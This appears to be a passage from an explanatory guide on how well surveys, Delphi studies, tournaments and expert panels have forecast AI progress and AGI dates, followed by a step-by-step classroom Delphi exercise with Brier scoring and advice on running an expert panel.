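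AI researchers of the time were more cautious about human-level AI. In a one-off survey in 1972, Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the level of a human adult. According to Open Philanthropy, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* puts the median at about fifty years, or roughly 2022, though the poll offered only a few dates to choose from. Researchers in almost all later surveys expected a shorter wait. The field's forecast for a typewriter was still decades too early, perhaps because each product seemed to need only a few more steps.

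### Japan's surveys, and Delphi studies without dates

The longest series of Delphi studies that includes AI dates comes from Japan, where the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) now runs the national surveys of science and technology. These are true Delphi studies, in which thousands of experts estimate dates for hundreds of developments. About two-thirds of the topics in the early surveys were judged to have come true at least in part, but that figure covers every field of science and does not show how many years off the AI dates were.

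Other recent Delphi studies about AI have no dates to check. *Generative AI-powered social robots in education* (Tisza, Markopoulos and colleagues, 2025) used the method to collect opportunities and challenges. *Forecasting AI Progress* used a small panel to rate research topics. Of the 32 experts invited, 15 took part and 12 finished the second round. One of the topics the experts rated most important was how to validate forecasts, including those only partly settled.

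The Delphi study of 24 AI risks described earlier was much larger, with 272 experts. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that they also judged who should deal with each risk and which of 14 industries it threatens most. The closest they came to forecasting a date was estimating the chance of a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a harm that is hard to measure, such as the collapse of democratic norms. Even with sensible precautions, the experts put the chance above 5% for all 24 risks.

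These forecasts can be checked soon, but they will be hard to score. The panel gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance each if no extra precautions were taken. If the 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they all depended on the same underlying event, it would be 10%. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be strong evidence against the panel's forecasts if the risks were independent, but almost no evidence if they all depended on one event.

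### The same milestones in 2016 and 2022

AI Impacts has asked researchers about the same 32 milestones in several surveys, with no feedback between answers. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander scored the 2016 and 2022 surveys against what AI could do by 2023, with judges helping to settle doubtful cases.

The 352 researchers surveyed in 2016 forecast well. Of the milestones that could be scored, six came before their median date and six after. Only one result fell outside the range they were 90% sure of, because they were too confident that AI would soon beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds. They correctly predicted 2023 as the year AI would write a passable high-school history essay.

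The 2022 survey asked a mostly new group of about 740 researchers the same questions, and their forecasts were poor. Nine milestones had been reached by 2023, all before the median predicted date and eight outside the 90% range. The researchers also gave future dates for things AI had already done. For example, they expected AI to play poker at championship level in 2027, but a program had done so in 2019. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey closed, and the judges ruled that it met five milestones that the researchers had placed four to ten years away. The predicted order of the milestones had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

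Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as six for something hard but not impossible, whatever year it is. Someone who does this would say 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022. The typical date moved three years later between the surveys, halfway between the six years expected if everyone did this and the zero expected if everyone kept their original dates. On this reading, the 2016 group was partly lucky, because the number of years it usually gave for medium-hard tasks happened to match how long AI took to do them.

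The 2016 forecasts also look worse now than they did in 2023. Respondents that year thought AI would prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, and the 2022 group said 2037. Neither forecast could count as a miss in 2023, because neither the event nor the dates had arrived. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. That is about 40 years ahead of the first forecast and 11 ahead of the second. Scoring long-range forecasts early tends to leave out the ones that are much too late.

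### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which was closer to a Delphi but involved far more argument. It included 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Over four months, participants answered alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments before revising their forecasts a last time. Because they argued openly in teams, the tournament was not a true Delphi and instead resembled a very long nominal group exercise with prizes.

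The organisers gave prizes for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. Nobody can check a forecast for 2060 in time to award a prize, so for distant questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. This encourages people to take care, but also to stay near the answer they expect from everyone else.

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports the answers to two questions about advanced AI. The first was when a single system would be able to pass four tests: go undetected through two hours of questioning by judges trying to tell it from a person, answer questions across many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in at most 100 hours of play. The second was how likely the philosopher Nick Bostrom was to affirm, by a given year, that AGI exists.

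| Group | Median date for the four tests (90% range) | Chance Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2060 (2035 to 2120) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 2046 (2029 to 2097) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 2046 (2029 to 2100) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Some of these numbers come from very few people. About 33 superforecasters and nine AI experts gave dates for the four tests, and only five AI experts answered the question about Bostrom.

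After four months of trying to persuade each other, the superforecasters and the experts were 14 years apart. They disagreed on most of the tournament's questions, and most strongly on those about AI. On the date of the four tests, the standard deviation of the superforecasters' answers fell by 38%, while that of the AI experts' answers rose by 35%. On the Bostrom question, it fell by 42% among the superforecasters and tripled among the AI experts. With five people, one person changing their answer could account for the tripling. Still, exchanging reasons at length doesn't guarantee convergence, even when people are paid to predict each other's answers.

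A survey after the tournament showed that many people did not hold firm views about dates. When asked directly about AI cheap and capable enough to substitute fully for human labour, the superforecasters gave a median chance of 13% by 2070. About 26% of them put that chance at 50% or more, yet about 38% agreed that AGI would arrive within 50 years, or by around 2070. Their median chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year was 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so some of them must have contradicted themselves.

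The four-test question is still open, although current models easily handle the general-knowledge and programming parts. To settle it, someone must also run a two-hour test with determined judges and have the same system learn an old video game, which AI companies have little reason to do. Another question in the tournament, on when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, gave a clearer result. The superforecasters' median forecast was 2035 and the AI experts' was 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

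The tournament's incentives and long discussions didn't make its superforecasters more accurate on this question than the forecasters on Metaculus, a public website. When the tournament closed in October 2022, Metaculus forecasters gave 2028 for a somewhat easier version of the four tests and 2040 for a harder one. The superforecasters gave 2060 for the version in between, which already looked late by comparison and looks even later given AI progress since then.

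### LEAP's panel and its near-term forecasts

The institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), started in June 2025 and surveys its members about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes a panel of 339 experts by that autumn, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at the leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The experts typically spent 44 minutes on each survey and gave written reasons for their answers.

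LEAP is a repeated survey rather than a Delphi, because nobody asks members to reconsider their answers after seeing the group's. They can read the results once the institute publishes them. Most of the surveys ask new questions, but the institute did repeat one question after nine months, about how large AI's impact would be by 2040.

The panel's computer scientists, economists, industry members and policy specialists gave similar forecasts on average, although individuals disagreed widely. The mix of professions therefore made little difference to the panel's forecasts.

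Several of LEAP's near-term questions can now be checked. The table gives the typical expert forecast unless it says otherwise.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 60% chance by 2040 | OpenAI published a computer-checked solution in September 2026 |
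| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |
| Share of US work that AI assists (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The FrontierMath problems resemble ones that might take a doctoral student several days. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast that AI would score 90% or more by 2030, and AI passed that level about four years early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* observes that AI often reaches the top of leading benchmarks within two years of their release. FrontierMath came out in November 2024, so this rough rule would have given the experts a better forecast of late 2026.

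Todd, a writer on AI and a LEAP member, made the same mistake. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 40% by the end of 2025. He says he had not fully appreciated that steady progress makes a score follow an S-shaped curve, on which going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year and its odds keep growing at that rate, it will reach about 8%, 15% and 26% in the next three years. Someone who adds two points a year would expect 6%, 8% and 10%.

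The longest-standing success in AI forecasting came from extending a measured trend. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of chess programs since 1965 and extended the line, according to *Forecasting AI Progress*. They correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

The forecast of software tasks has so far held up better than Todd suggests. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take human experts. Todd writes that AI reached the typical forecast of three hours in April 2026, eight months early. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR published the result, for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. The result was 3 hours 6 minutes, above the public's median forecast of 3 hours but below the experts' 3.4 and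 the superforecasters' 3.5. With more than seven months of the year left, the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts were very likely to be too low as well. In October, Todd thought his own forecast of six hours was on track.

It is unclear whether the forecast for work hours should count as a miss. LEAP had told its members that AI assisted about 2% of work hours in late 2024, but a later version of the same research put the share at 4.1%. People who forecast 4% for the end of 2025 were predicting that the share would double. If the 5.7% comes from the same measure as the 4.1%, the share grew by about 40%. In that case, the forecasters overestimated the growth, but their forecasts were still too low because the starting figure they were given was too low.

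### Experts, superforecasters and company leaders

Todd compares several groups over the 18 months to October 2026 and concludes that nearly everyone underestimated AI progress, superforecasters and the public most of all and AI experts less so. In his view, only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly.

The older evidence fits his ranking of experts and superforecasters. In 2022 the superforecasters gave later dates than the experts for the four tests and the mathematics olympiad, and in LEAP's 2025 surveys they expected slightly less progress. They developed their skill on questions about elections, wars and economies that settle within a year or so, and Hadshar points out that there is little evidence it carries over to technical subjects or distant dates. Even short-range AI questions seem to be harder than most. According to figures Alexander cites,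 Metaculus forecasts beat a simple formula based on how often events had happened before, but by a smaller margin on 56 AI questions than on the full set of 1,373.

By spring 2026 the order had reversed, with superforecasters expecting AI milestones sooner than experts did. The superforecasters' median year for AI completing eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. Both superforecasters and experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, but their median years if it does arrive were 2047 and 2050, respectively. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose by 0.39 in nine months, compared with 0.20 for the experts, on a ten-point scale where 8 means a technology as important as electricity.

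Superforecasters' estimates have shifted even more since 2022, when they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The more recent forecast gives an 80% chance of AGI, with half of that probability falling by 2047, or roughly a 40% chance by that year. The people and definitions differ, and the 13% came from a quick survey with no prizes, but differences in wording are unlikely to explain the whole change. Good forecasters should arguably revise quickly when they are wrong about AI, but this does not help anyone who relied on the 2022 dates.

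Company leaders' forecasts are harder to score. The leaders have seen models that the public hasn't, and they also have products to sell and money to raise. Todd suggests that when they promised something within six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked well. That rule applies to the near future and was fitted afterward to public remarks, many of them too vague to check. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) says these leaders expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. It is now 2026, and no system clearly meets LEAP's standard in every non-physical occupation. Applying Todd's factor of one to three to a leader's two-year prediction from 2025 gives a range of 2027 to 2031, which can't be checked yet.

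Scenarios can be scored a little more strictly. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes an unusually fast route to superhuman AI. Its creators estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario describes. Revenue has grown faster than in the scenario, which has the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion.

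AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everybody. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median date for AI to solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted such progress. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Fourteen months after Schmidt's forecast, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its models, to the Navier–Stokes problem. One successful prediction doesn't show that Schmidt is a good forecaster, since many people make bold predictions and the few that come true get remembered.

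### From missed benchmarks to the date of AGI

Even if experts have underestimated the pace of AI progress so far, their record is not enough to determine how much, if at all, to correct their date for AGI. In 2025 they expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, about five years ahead, but it took about one. Subtracting the same four years from their AGI median of 2050 gives 2046. Shrinking the wait in the same proportion, from 24 years to about five, gives 2031.

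The misses are also weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be, because they share causes. FrontierMath and the Millennium Prize Problem are both mathematics. LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, also has answers that a computer can check. AI scored 53% on it by the end of 2025, while Todd had expected 23% by the end of 2026. AI companies have found it especially effective to train models on problems with checkable answers, and underestimating the effect of that training could produce all three errors. By the formula for correlated errors, five misses with a correlation of 0.6 provide about as much evidence as 1.5 independent ones. Revenue is more independent evidence, though better programming tools explain part of that too.

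The median expert gave the Millennium Prize question a 60% chance by 2040, and the event happened, so the panel leaned the right way on that question. It happened surprisingly early, though. If the yearly chance stayed constant, a 60% chance over 15 years implies about a 7% chance in the first 14 months or so. Events that unlikely do happen, so one early result doesn't prove the forecast was bad.

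It should still change people's minds, by an amount that depends on what else they believe. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 75% chance that AI is on a slow path, on which a solution by September 2026 had a 7% chance, and a 25% chance that it is on a fast path, on which it had a 50% chance. After the solution, the probability of the fast path is

(0.25 × 0.5) / (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.07) = 70%

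If the expert also gives AGI a 20% chance by 2040 on the slow path and 80% on the fast one, her overall estimate rises from 35% to 62%. But this assumes that AI follows the same path in everything else as it does in mathematics. If she thinks success in mathematics is unrelated to how soon AI can run a law office, her estimate stays at 35%. Most of the disagreement about what the past two years mean for AGI is about how closely progress in mathematics is linked to progress in other work.

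The link is probably only partial. A benchmark problem is clearly stated and has a checkable answer, while much of a job consists of working out what the problem is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that benchmarks can also mislead because test questions get into the training data, though that can't explain the solution of an open problem, since nobody had published an answer. LEAP's definition of AGI requires top professional performance in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on whichever occupation takes AI longest to master. Forecasters who were too cautious about benchmarks were also right about the wider economy. Todd and most others expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and he finds none.

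The experts' forecasts of software tasks imply that AI progress will slow after 2026. In April 2026, the longest task that AI could do reliably took a person 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, which would require doubling about every seven months. Their median year for eight-hour tasks was 2030, so each doubling after 2026 would take 29 to 39 months. The two medians may come from different people, and some experts may have good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as limits on money, chips or electricity. Others may simply have picked a year that felt far enough away. The experts gave their AGI dates in the same survey, four months before AI solved the Millennium Prize Problem. If dates like 2050 depend on a similar slowdown, we can't tell from the forecasts that have come due whether it will happen.

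## Running a Delphi on AI dates in a class

A class is a convenient size for a Delphi. Rowe and Wright recommend five to 20 panel members, and cite an experiment by Brockhoff in which panels of five, seven, nine and 11 people were about equally accurate. But students know little about how AI works, and many will try to guess what the teacher thinks, especially if they expect a grade. Friends also compare answers, and if 20 students settle on dates in pairs, the class has given only ten independent answers.

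Students in one class have also read much the same things, which leaves them little to tell each other. Rowe and Wright mention a 1990 study by Sniezek in which Delphi did no better than averaging, and point out that everyone on her panels had the same information. Delphi can also help less when students know little about the subject. When Riggs (1983) asked students to forecast the points margin in college football games, Delphi improved their forecasts more for the game they knew more about.

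### Lay and expert predictions of AI

It might not matter that students know little about AI if experts predict AI dates no better. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, reached roughly that conclusion from a collection of 257 published predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They classed 62 of these as expert and 33 as non-expert. Both groups favoured dates 16 to 25 years ahead, which made up 34% of the expert predictions and 39% of the non-expert ones. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

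The comparison rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how people justified their predictions, in which "expert authority" was one option. An expert who gave an argument could therefore count as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on experts could count as an expert. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and at least four other people were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong redid the comparison, grouping the predictions by who had made them.

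| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different, and people outside the field are the most sceptical, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". One argument in the 2012 paper still holds after the correction. Psychologists have found that experts judge best when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody who predicts human-level AI gets that feedback. Years of building AI may therefore do little to help someone predict when human-level AI will arrive.

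These figures don't measure accuracy, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* does, for 38 questions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament that have now settled. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the third percentile of the tournament. The questions were all short-range and covered energy and weapons as well as AI. Students are probably closer to the educated public than to the tournament's participants, so a class should expect to do worse than experts on questions that settle soon, though there is no such evidence for distant dates.

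A teacher can't correct for this by moving the class's dates in one direction. The public's date for eight-hour software tasks was seven years later than that of LEAP's experts. But *How fast is AI going to develop?* reports that in the study by Karger and colleagues, 401 members of the public and 52 AI specialists were both somewhat more inclined than superforecasters to expect rapid progress by 2030.

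### A Delphi exercise from 1977

Teachers have used Delphi in class for decades. *Delphi in the Classroom* (Napier, House and Paralkar, 1977) describes a trial in a business game at the University of Arkansas. Teams of students ran companies for eight periods while an index of economic activity rose and fell. Four teams used a two-round Delphi to forecast the index, with four other teams as their "experts", and another four fitted a straight line to past values. The Delphi teams' forecasts followed the index more closely, but their profits as a share of sales were no better over the last four periods.

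The straight-line forecast was easy to beat. The index went from 104 to 99 over the first four periods and then climbed to 112. A line through the first four values gives about 88 for the eighth period, so almost any forecast of a recovery would have been closer. The Delphi teams also had outside information that the others lacked. Napier and colleagues thought their sample was too small for a clear conclusion and offered the exercise as an outline for further experiments.

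### Two meetings, step by step

The following procedure is for about 20 students and two one-hour meetings a few days apart, with the teacher as facilitator.

| Step | Purpose | How it commonly goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first meeting, the teacher writes down their own dates and seals them in an envelope | Students can't defer to a view they haven't heard | The teacher nods at one answer and frowns at another |
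| Students read a one-page fact sheet | Everyone knows enough to have a reason | The sheet includes somebody's forecast, and students copy it |
| Students read five questions and ask what they mean | Everyone answers the same question | A query about wording turns into a debate about the answer |
| Students answer alone on paper, with one written reason per question | The class has a record of what each student thought independently | Friends sit together, or someone asks a chatbot |
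| Between meetings, the teacher draws an anonymous chart and adds the reasons for the earliest and latest dates | Students see how far they disagree, and why | Handwriting or a favourite topic gives a student away |
| At the second meeting, students see the chart and answer again | They can use what the others know | They move to the middle because it looks safe |
| If the stopping rule allows it, students answer a third time | A new argument gets a hearing | The teacher keeps going until everyone agrees |
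| The teacher opens the envelope | Students can question the teacher's reasons too | The class treats the teacher's date as the right answer |

The fact sheet should contain evidence for both early and late dates. A sheet prepared in early 2027 could use METR's latest results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the length of tasks AI can complete had been doubling every four months. It also reports that METR's staff said none of the AI-designed tests they saw were useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

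Students will need help to interpret such figures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an AI with a time horizon of eight hours can do something closer to what a new employee could do in that time than to a professional's daily work. Most of the tasks involve software. The teacher can also hand out four short readings to different groups of five students, so that they have something to tell each other. One reading might be about robot hands and another about the history of driverless cars.

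These five events make a varied set:

| Event | Why it is useful |
|---|---|
| A household can buy a robot that cooks and serves a simple dinner in a kitchen new to it | Everyone can picture it |
| AI passes the test on 100 office tasks described earlier | It comes closest to AGI |
| A passenger can order a driverless taxi to the school gate | Students know the local roads |
| A national exam board lets AI mark final-year essays with no human marker | It depends on trust as much as on technology |
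| METR reports an AI that completes month-long software tasks 80% of the time | Students can extend a measured trend |

The last event needs a rule for what happens if METR stops publishing the figure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities tested by METR are also getting harder to measure.

For each event, students estimate the chance that it happens by each of the four fixed years used earlier, then give a 50% year or "none". The 50% year comes last because, as Rowe and Wright note, people who start with a middle value tend to stay too close to it, which makes their range too narrow. Rowe and Wright also recommend asking for frequencies instead of probabilities where possible. In one experiment, students were overconfident about single answers but accurately estimated how many they had got right in total.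 A teacher could ask, "Out of 100 futures that all start from today, in how many has this happened by the end of 2032?", although nobody has shown that this wording helps.

Some students will say they have no idea. A participant in *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* used a random number generator to pick a year, got 2158 and then 2083, and asked why anyone's guess should be better. A student who feels this way can give a good answer by spreading the chances widely over the four years.

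Suppose the first answers about the dinner robot produce this chart, with one dot per student:

| 50% year | Students |
|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | ●●●● |
| 2030–2034 | ●●●●●●● |
| 2035–2039 | ●● |
| 2040–2049 | ●●● |
| 2050 or later | ●●● |
| None | ● |

Below it, the teacher writes that the median is 2034 and the middle half runs from 2030 to 2042. The student with the earliest date, 2027, wrote, "Robots already do this in videos. Someone just has to sell one." The student who wrote "none" explained, "If it burns down a kitchen the company gets sued, so there will always be a person watching." The first student is thinking about skill and the second about the law, so they may not disagree about robots. A student who had considered only skill can now consider the law too.

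Rowe and Wright would show everybody's reasons, but a class of 20 answering five questions would produce 100. A workable compromise is to print all 20 reasons for one question and, for the others, two from each end of the range of forecasts. The teacher should type the reasons in the students' own words, because it is easy to improve the arguments one agrees with when paraphrasing.

At the second meeting, students get their first answers back along with the chart. The teacher tells them that keeping an answer is as acceptable as changing it. On the new sheet, they tick a box if they have changed their 50% year by more than two years, and write down any reason that is not already on the chart.

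The ticks and new reasons make a stopping rule easy to apply. The teacher might allow a third round on a question only if at least five students moved by more than two years and at least one gave a new reason. The thresholds are arbitrary, but fixing them in advance prevents the teacher from stopping when the forecast reaches a convenient date. Three rounds should be the limit, and two will often be enough, since Dalkey's *Experiments in Group Prediction* reports that most convergence happens between the first and second.

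After the envelope, the class can compare its dates with other people's. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suits this because it covers the dates given by five groups of forecasters and the weaknesses of each group. As of February 2026, for example, Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, but their definition requires robotic skills and doesn't require the ability to do long projects.

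### Feedback or second thoughts

Students may change their answers at the second meeting only because they have had longer to think. A student who carelessly wrote 2075 will probably write something earlier next time, with or without a chart. The teacher can separate the effect of extra time from the effect of the chart by changing one step.

Before the second meeting, the teacher shuffles the first answer sheets and deals them into two piles of ten. Students whose sheets are in one pile get their old answers back with the chart and reasons, while the others get back only their old answers. Everyone then answers again in silence, and the teacher collects the sheets. Finally, the students who had no chart receive it and answer once more, so that everyone's last answer follows feedback.

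Suppose that in both halves of the class, the first dates are on average nine years from the class median. In the second answers, the average distance falls to five years among students who saw the chart and to eight among those who didn't. About one year of the four-year drop among students who saw the chart is then due to second thoughts, and about three years are due to feedback. An answer of "none" has no distance from the median, so it is simpler to count how many students moved towards the median.

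With 20 students, even a large difference may be luck. Suppose seven of the ten students with the chart moved towards the median, and three of the ten without it. If the chart had no effect, the same ten students would have moved anyway, and only the shuffle decided which group they were in. There are 184,756 ways to split 20 students into two groups of ten, and in 18% of them one group gets at least seven of the ten who moved. A split of eight to two is much more convincing, since a difference at least that large would happen by chance only 2.3% of the time.

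Changes in AI researchers' forecasts have been hard to interpret for the same reason. *Forecasting AI Progress* compared answers that a group of researchers gave a few years apart. The year by which their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was so small that this 14-year change was not statistically significant.

Repeating the exercise in other classes would help more than adding students to one class, because everyone in a class reacts to the same chart. One unusually persuasive reason could shift the answers of all ten students who read it. The teacher would need factual questions like Dalkey's to test whether feedback also makes answers more accurate.

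The class's date is also uncertain. Even if the 20 students were a random sample of the school, the method described earlier would only narrow the school's median to between 2030 and 2042.

### Three forecasts to score before the end of term

Students can find out how good their short-range forecasts are by adding three yes-or-no questions to the first answer sheet:

1. Will METR publish a longer time horizon than any it has published so far?
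2. Will an AI finish first in the next Metaculus Cup, a regular forecasting competition?
3. Will the school change its written rules on students' use of AI?

Each question needs a deadline before the end of term, a source that will settle it, and a person to judge doubtful cases. The judge's decisions can change the scores. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* says that some of its verdicts were subjective. When the scorer changed two of them, the experts' score went from 0.19 to 0.21.

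That score is the Brier score, on which lower is better. If *p* is the probability a student gave and *o* is the outcome (1 or 0), the formula for *n* questions is:

*B* = [(*p*₁ − *o*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *o*₂)² + … + (*p*ₙ − *o*ₙ)²] / *n*

A student who gives 70% to an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. If it doesn't happen, the score is 0.7², or 0.49.

Under this formula, students get their lowest expected score, which is the best one, by reporting what they believe. A student who believes the chance is 70% can expect an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if she writes 70%, and 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 if she writes 100%. A prize for the best score removes this incentive, because students are then more likely to win if they gamble. If all 20 students tossed a coin for each of the three questions and wrote 0% or 100%, there would be a 93% chance that at least one got a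 perfect score. Three questions are also far too few to identify the best forecasters in the class.

Scoring the class's average forecast is more informative. If three students give 90%, 70% and 20% to an event that happens, their scores average 0.25, but their mean forecast of 60% gets a better score, 0.16. The mean forecast never scores worse than the individual forecasts do on average, a result known as the diversity prediction theorem. The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar gain in its tournament, where the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's.

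If the class's average forecasts are 80%, 60% and 30%, and only the first event happens, the class scores (0.04 + 0.36 + 0.09) / 3, or about 0.16. A useful baseline is to predict that nothing will change, which means a 0% chance that the school's rules change. Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat a similar baseline.

A chatbot is another good opponent, as long as the teacher enters it separately. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times) reports that AIs took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found no significant difference between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. But an ordinary chatbot may lack the tools that the winning bots use.

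The teacher should not give the best scorers' AI dates extra weight. In the tournament, people's accuracy on short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks, so that accuracy could not be used to judge whose long-term views to trust.

### Reporting the result

A report on the dinner robot, written at the end of term, could read:

In January 2027 and again a week later, twenty students privately estimated when a household would be able to buy a robot that cooks and serves a simple dinner, without help, in a kitchen new to it. The median year by which they gave this a 50% chance was 2034 before they saw each other's answers (middle half 2030 to 2042) and 2035 afterwards (middle half 2031 to 2040). One student gave no 50% year in either round. On average, the final answers gave a 42% chance by the end of 2032. Students mainly disagreed about whether companies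 would risk selling such a robot. Seven of the ten students who saw a chart of the first answers moved towards the median, compared with three of the ten who did not, but this difference could be due to chance. Four students had discussed the question between meetings. On three other questions resolved during the term, the class's average forecasts had a Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% each time. The students were not a representative sample, and the narrower range in the second round does not make the date more reliable.

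The school newspaper will probably shorten this to "Robots to cook dinner by 2035". Even a one-sentence summary should include the range from 2031 to 2040.

### Changes for an expert panel

A teacher already has a panel, but the facilitator of an expert study has to recruit one. Inviting people from a list, such as researchers in several fields who have recently published papers, is better than taking whoever volunteers. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* suggests that experts who publish predictions unprompted may think differently from those who answer a survey. Its only evidence is Michie's poll, in which just one expert expected human-level AI within ten years. The report should state how many people the facilitator invited and how many accepted.

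Experts also drop out. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts out of a panel of 339. The Forecasting Research Institute could match answers to LEAP's first and eighth surveys for 264 experts and superforecasters. Rowe and Wright point out that nobody knows whether the people who leave a Delphi are the worst forecasters or just the ones with the least time.

Dropout between rounds can look like a change of mind. Suppose the five members with the latest dates leave the panel of 20 in the chart above, and the other 15 repeat their first answers: 2027, 2028, 2028, 2029, 2030, 2030, 2031, 2032, 2033, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2037, 2040 and 2042. The median falls from 2034 to 2032, and the range of the middle half shrinks from 12 years to six. The facilitator should therefore measure convergence only among people who answered both rounds.

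Each round needs two or three weeks instead of an hour, since experts have other work and may want to look things up. News is more likely to break over that time. If a company releases a striking new model between rounds, the facilitator can ask members whether it affected their answers. Experts may also find faults in the questions that students would miss, so it helps to ask them to comment on a draft before the first round.

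Members should declare their interests before they answer, including employers, shares, research grants and dates they have already defended in public. An interest should not disqualify anyone, because the people with the most at stake, such as the leaders of AI companies, may also know the most. The facilitator can publish the median with and without members who have a financial interest, but should keep the declarations out of the feedback during the rounds. On a panel of 15, "works for an AI company" may be enough to identify someone.
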